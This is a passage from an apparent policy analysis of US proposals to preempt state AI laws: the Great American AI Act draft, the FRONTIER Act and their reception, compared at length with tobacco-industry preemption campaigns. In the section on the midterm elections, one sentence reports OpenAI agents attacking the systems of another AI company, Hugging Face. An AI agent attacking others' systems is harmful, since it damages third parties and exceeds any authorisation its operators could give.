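The threat to broadband money had some effect before anyone carried it out. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for listing onerous laws. The Florida House refused to advance an AI "Bill of Rights" that Republican Governor Ron DeSantis wanted.

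Other states went ahead with AI laws. Connecticut required employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Connecticut, Washington and Utah required developers to embed data in photos and video that shows whether AI made or altered them. MultiState found that state AI legislation was still increasing in 2026, with sponsors in both parties.

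In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law setting a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because development is inherently interstate and affects national security. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. But the plan was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the plan would have let states enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

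### The Great American AI Act

The next proposal offered federal regulation in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner in the House. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to join him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, with two more sponsors from each party.

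For three years, the draft would have preempted state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules on how people use or deploy AI. "Development" covered everything a developer does before release, including choosing what to train a model for, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named several state laws the draft would override. The office described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected the preemption clause to reach further.

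| State law | Subject | Effect of the draft | Whose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety of the most advanced models | Preempted | Trahan's office |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Preempted | Trahan's office, Bullock |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks in AI content | Partly preempted | Trahan's office |
| Texas TRAIGA | Includes building AI to make child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly preempted | Bullock |
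| Colorado SB 189 | The 2026 replacement for the AI Act | Almost certainly preempted | Bullock |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Children's safety with chatbots | Uncertain | Bullock |

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, but the sponsor's office is the better authority on this point. Bullock also treats the law as one the draft would plainly preempt.

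Bullock's wider reading depends on how courts would interpret "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. Courts could apply it only to state laws that name AI development, or also to laws that have the effect of regulating it. Bullock expected them to look at effects, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations. The Court held that the sales ban was preempted because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A child-safety law for chatbots might be preempted for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

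In return, the draft would have imposed federal duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

1. Each would have to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also cover theft of the model and risks from its use inside the company.
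2. It would have to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, and report serious incidents to the government.
3. Independent auditors, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would regularly assess its safety practices.
4. It would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

Bullock thought these duties would be stronger than the state laws they would replace, largely because federal officials could write detailed rules. California's law lets a company comply by publishing a plan with little in it, as Bullock says xAI has done. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for clients by being lenient. Federal rules could set minimum standards for the plans and address auditors' conflicts of interest. But the draft did not specify what would happen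 if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, and it protected whistleblowers only when they reported a breach of federal law. Bullock supported the federal duties but concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

### Reactions to the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their party's AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The presidents of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

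Safety groups liked parts of the federal framework but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the bill would turn a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. ARI had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

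Some conservatives also opposed preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter". On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove it. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. State legislators of both parties had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, so the near-even split probably reflects that interest more than how Republicans in Congress would vote.

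Many technology companies had wanted preemption so that they would not have to follow differing state laws, but NetChoice, a trade group for the industry, complained that the bargain's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets.

### The narrower FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the parts dealing with frontier models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill's preemption clause covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' decisions about their own use of AI. This version would probably not preempt California's training-data law, because that law does not concern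 catastrophic risk.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although its bar on "new substantive obligations" might suggest that existing laws would stay. According to the summary, the text lacks the draft's three-year limit. The narrower preemption may therefore last longer.

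The federal duties now depend on a developer's size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. Of these companies, those that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must hire an independent body to assess their safety continuously.

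The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. In June the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and Bullock had criticised that decision as improvised and lacking due process.

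The change won over some critics. Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This is consistent with Bullock's 2025 advice to preempt state laws only on subjects that Congress had regulated itself. The endorsements came from policy and safety groups rather than AI developers, and several had reservations. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

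### After the midterm elections

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September without reaching the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged House leaders to act after OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

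In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework, not necessarily from Trahan's agreement with Obernolte.

Trahan has moved towards the Democratic critics. On 19 November her office published a new outline proposing floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in place. On the same day Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation, another possible starting point for the new Congress.

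Floor preemption would answer the objection that the June draft turned a floor into a ceiling, but companies would still face different laws in different states. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is unclear when a state requires stricter audits but less incident reporting than the federal law. Democrats will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

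## How well the tobacco comparison fits AI

Critics were comparing technology companies with tobacco companies before Congress took up the AI moratorium. Snow (2024), in *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground*, made the comparison about privacy law. Jake Snow is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, and the ACLU was then urging Congress not to override state privacy laws. Snow describes a strategy of three steps:

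1. An industry facing public anger gets weak laws passed in place of strong ones. Tobacco companies promoted smoking sections. Technology companies promoted weak privacy laws such as Virginia's of 2021, whose text, Snow writes, came from an Amazon lobbyist.
2. The industry complains that differing laws form a "patchwork".
3. It asks a higher level of government to preempt them all, including the strong ones.

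These steps describe the privacy fight better than they describe tobacco or AI. Tobacco companies usually put the weak standard and the preemption in a single bill, and the 2025 AI moratorium included no standard.

Snow also writes that the Accommodation Program was "ultimately aimed at federal preemption of indoor smoking laws". Philip Morris's own papers suggest that it was aimed at state preemption instead. Ellen Merlo's 1994 speeches tied the programme to state laws. In a 1995 speech quoted in SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation*, another executive, Steven Parrish, told colleagues that the company had passed preemptive laws in 17 states and wanted them in all 50. Snow's evidence for a federal aim is a remark by Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, that the industry preferred federal preemption and otherwise settled for the states, but Crawford was describing a general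 preference rather than this programme.

Snow mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several subjects on which Congress should not preempt the states. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* later argued similarly that weak federal AI standards written by industry would work like a moratorium, but it did not mention tobacco. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against the preemption of local law, did mention smoking bans in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026). That comparison has little to do with lobbying methods, though. Zellers used it to argue that nobody has an absolute right to use a computer as they please, any more than to smoke indoors.

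### Where and when industries seek preemption

Tobacco executives were frank about why they wanted to take decisions away from local governments. Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote in 1994 that a small group of campaigners could have more effect locally than in a larger jurisdiction, and that the solution was statewide preemption. Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute said the country had 95,000 local governments, while the industry's resources were limited. The Tobacco Policy Center (2017) quotes both remarks.

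AI companies face 50 states, a more manageable number, and have had some success there. Governors vetoed broad AI bills in California and Virginia, Texas narrowed its bill before passing it, and Colorado rewrote its law. Congress has declined several times to pass preemption. Snow reports that the seven largest technology companies spent nearly $70 million on lobbying in 2021, but there is little evidence so far that this money buys more influence in Washington than in the states. A simpler explanation for why companies want preemption is that one negotiation costs less than 50. That would appeal even to a company prepared to accept strict rules.

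Other industries have also asked Congress to override state rules, with different results. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how food manufacturers did so for nutrition labels in the late 1980s. Congress agreed, but it wrote tough federal rules and let the states enforce them.

Industries commonly seek preemption when state or local laws begin to spread, so the similar timing of the tobacco and AI campaigns is not very distinctive. Tobacco companies sought preemption while local ordinances were spreading, and House Republicans proposed the AI moratorium a few months after a year in which 41 states had passed 107 AI laws. Car makers asked for national emissions standards in the 1960s once New York and Pennsylvania had begun to consider following California. Congress overrode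 Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food less than a month after it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that preemption makes most sense after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. In September 2025 they judged that conflicting state rules on building AI models were plausible but had not yet arrived, which makes the moratorium early by their standard.

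### The patchwork argument

The campaigns for tobacco and AI preemption both objected to a "patchwork" of laws. Snow quotes tobacco-backed opinion articles that said a "patchwork of local laws is no way to fight smoking", and industry-funded studies of what such a patchwork would cost chain restaurants. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal AI standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

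The argument for uniform rules is much stronger for AI than it was for smoking. Smoke stays in a room, so a restaurant in Pittsburgh needed to know only Pittsburgh's rule, and a chain could follow the local rule at each branch. A developer typically trains one model and sells it in every state, so a single state's rule on training can affect customers everywhere. Frazier and Thierer (2025) defended the proposed moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They gave the example of bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required reports and regular outside audits, and thought the combined cost would fall hardest on small companies.

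Fu and Phillips-Robins agree in part. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products, costs a great deal to create and relatively little to supply to each extra customer. This creates a national market, where uniform rules save money. But they see no such advantage in uniform rules for AI that assesses mortgage applications or drives cars, which states already regulate. The moratorium covered these uses as well as the building of models. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

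Supporters also exaggerated the size of the patchwork of state AI laws. Frazier and Thierer cite more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, but most bills never become law. In 2024, 22 states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted or required labels on AI in political advertising. Many of that year's other AI laws set up study groups or funded research. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found only 26 laws from 2025 that imposed broad duties on private companies. The case for uniformity has grown stronger since, because California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of the most advanced models.

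Even a good case for a single national rule does not settle how strict that rule should be. According to *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions*, Congress replaced differing state restrictions in 1990 when it banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights. Aircraft cross state lines much as AI models do, and the uniform rule Congress chose for them was a strict one.

### Preemption inside other bills

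Tobacco lobbyists often attached preemption to bills that legislators wanted for other reasons. In Hawaii in 2018, a late addition to a bill funding kidney dialysis centres would have stopped counties from regulating tobacco, according to a statement by three health charities in Hawaii Free Press' *HB1895* (2018). Republicans in Congress did much the same with AI preemption, putting it into a tax bill and then trying to add it to the defence bill. But legislators often attach measures to bills that have to pass, so the tactic mainly suggests that supporters doubted AI preemption could pass alone.

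The June 2026 draft looks more like the genuine tobacco control bills to which lobbyists added preemption, because safety groups could not get the federal duties it contains without also accepting preemption. The important difference is that the draft's own sponsors proposed this trade and published it for comment.

### Congress and the states

A city has only the powers its state gives it, so a state legislature can usually take them back. States do not get their powers from Congress, which can override state law only where the Constitution gives it authority. However, Congress's power over interstate commerce covers most of the AI industry.

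Fu and Phillips-Robins point to another limit of the comparison. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate on a subject. The federal law must also regulate the private parties involved. This gave opponents of the moratorium a legal argument that cities never had against a state smoking law, though it might not have succeeded. Frazier and Thierer cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress preempted state and local measures without replacing them with a new regime, but those laws covered much narrower subjects than AI.

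Courts also sometimes presume that a federal law leaves the states' traditional powers over health and safety in place unless Congress clearly intended to displace them. Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers disagree about whether this presumption applies to express preemption. If it does, judges would read an unclear AI preemption clause in the states' favour.

### A weak standard or none

The moratorium looks more drastic than the tobacco bills because it sets no standard, though in practice the difference was sometimes small, as with the ventilation standard in California's 1993 smoking bill. State legislatures also preempt local rules without setting any of their own. Several, for example, have barred cities from regulating the toys that restaurants give away with children's meals, but have not regulated the toys themselves.

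Frazier and Thierer answer that the moratorium would not have left AI unregulated, because general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still have applied. A reply to them, the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, calls the choice between one federal standard and a patchwork a false one. On this view, blocking state AI laws would have left almost no lasting federal AI law in their place. This objection was fair in 2025 but has much less force against the June 2026 draft, which would have replaced the state laws with federal duties.

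### Motives

Tobacco companies' internal papers, most of which litigation made public after 1998, show why the companies wanted preemption. There is no comparable archive for AI companies, so critics infer their motives from what they lobby for. Such inferences are weak because a company that wanted no regulation and one that wanted a single set of rules might both have supported the moratorium.

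The lack of documents does not clear the AI companies either. Health campaigners turned out to be right about tobacco, though for most of the 1990s they had only a few leaked memos. A better test is which federal duties a company will accept in return for preemption. Philip Morris would settle in California only if it got both preemption and smoking sections. Anthropic has asked for a transparency standard, while the trade group NetChoice has objected to audits.

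Tobacco companies disagreed too, so the split between AI companies is not in itself a strong objection to the comparison. During a European debate on smoke-free rules, Philip Morris broke with an industry alliance and supported a total ban in shops, banks, hospitals and public transport, according to *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy*. It also asked for exemptions for tobacco products that do not burn, which suggests a commercial motive for supporting the ban. In the United States, the companies argued mostly over tactics. R.J. Reynolds doubted that Proposition 188 would work, but it did not campaign for stricter local laws. Anthropic went further by publicly opposing the moratorium.

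### ALEC and the bills against local AI rules

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies together with mostly conservative state legislators to write model bills, appears in both campaigns. In a 1996 speech, Merlo said Philip Morris would improve its contacts with several groups, including ALEC. That mention alone proves little, because Merlo also named the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which opposed the AI moratorium in 2025 (NCSL, 2025).

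The tobacco companies' funding of ALEC is better evidence. Anne Landman, an industry critic who searched its archive for the website PR Watch, reports that in 1995 Philip Morris was giving ALEC about $50,000 a year and R.J. Reynolds about $25,000, and that each had a seat on an ALEC board. Philip Morris also tried to get ALEC to pass a resolution supporting the Accommodation Program. ALEC's model Private Property Protection Act would have made governments compensate owners when a regulation lowered the value of their property. When a similar bill came up in Colorado in 1996, a Philip Morris lobbyist wrote, "I think this will work on smoking bans in the future".

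ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is also based on property rights. Under this model bill, a government could restrict the lawful private use of computers, software or AI only if the restriction was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interests it lists include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) has almost the same wording but also requires a risk management policy wherever AI controls critical infrastructure.

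The test applies to states as well as cities, so it is not purely a preemption clause. It would still bind cities more tightly, because a state legislature, unlike a city council, can amend the statute or write an exception into a later one.

The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted 12 bills in nine states that would limit local power over AI, eight from 2026 and four from 2025. By late April 2026, four had failed and only two, in Arizona and New Hampshire, were advancing.

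The total makes the trend look larger than it is, because the bills do quite different things:

- Five, in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, would create a right to compute. Most follow ALEC's model. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* confirms the link for the New Hampshire bill that was still moving.
- Three, in Georgia and Florida, would stop local governments from dealing with foreign-controlled AI systems. These limit what a city can use, not how it can regulate companies.
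- Two, in Illinois and New Hampshire, would bar all local regulation of AI. The New Hampshire bill has failed.

State bills that take away cities' power to regulate AI are the nearest equivalent of the tobacco laws. The main difference is that tobacco companies were responding to hundreds of existing local ordinances. Zellers thinks "corporate special interests" are behind the AI bills and are trying to get ahead of local regulation, but does not identify the companies.

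### The federal cigarette labelling law

The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 is a closer precedent for the federal AI proposals, because in it Congress preempted the states. The act required every cigarette pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". In exchange, it barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on the pack, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. This blocked a rule the Federal Trade Commission had adopted in 1964 that would have required warnings in advertisements too.

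The 1965 act's provisions on advertising expired on 1 July 1969. Congress then passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also expanded preemption from state-required health statements to any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising or promotion, with no expiry date.

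With cigarettes, the temporary federal limit on state regulation ended on time, but a broader, permanent one followed, although the public also gained a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. This history is relevant to proposals for a temporary limit on state AI regulation. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes a moratorium from preemption by saying that a moratorium only pauses state power. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) requests preemption for a limited period while Congress works out a national framework.

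Courts took decades to work out what the 1969 wording meant:

- In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1965 act had not blocked smokers' lawsuits. The 1969 act did block claims that later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings, but not claims of fraud or of a broken promise.
- In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), it struck down Massachusetts limits on cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds.
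- In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), it allowed smokers to sue over "light" cigarettes under Maine's general law against deceptive business practices.

The 2008 case is directly relevant to AI because the Court had to decide whether a general law is preempted when someone uses it against a specially protected industry. The justices split five to four, almost 40 years after Congress wrote the clause. Lawyers expect similar disputes over the exception for "generally applicable" laws in the AI bills.

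The labelling law also protected companies that broke part of it. In the January 1992 argument in *Cipollone*, a lawyer told the justices that leaving the required warning out of an advertisement was a misdemeanour with a $10,000 fine, but that the company kept its protection from state law. An AI bill could avoid this by preempting state law only for developers that comply with the federal duties.

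Congress loosened preemption in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which lets states and cities restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. The labelling law never stopped them from banning smoking in restaurants or workplaces. That law is therefore closer in breadth to the FRONTIER Act, which preempts state law on a few subjects, than to the 2025 moratorium.

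| Measure | Level of government | Standard set | Room for stricter rules | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 188 (1994, rejected) | State over cities and counties | Smoking allowed in part of each restaurant, and in bars and some workplaces | None for cities and counties; owners could ban smoking on their premises | None; changes needed a two-thirds vote of the legislature |
| Cigarette labelling law (1965) | Congress over states, cities and federal agencies | One health warning on each pack | None on health statements on packs or in advertisements; states could still restrict smoking and sales | Advertising provisions ended in July 1969; pack provisions had no end date |
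| AI moratorium (2025, House version) | Congress over states, cities and counties | None | Only through generally applicable laws | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Congress over states, cities and counties | Safety plans, reports and audits for large developers | None in laws specifically regulating model development; states could still regulate use | Three years |
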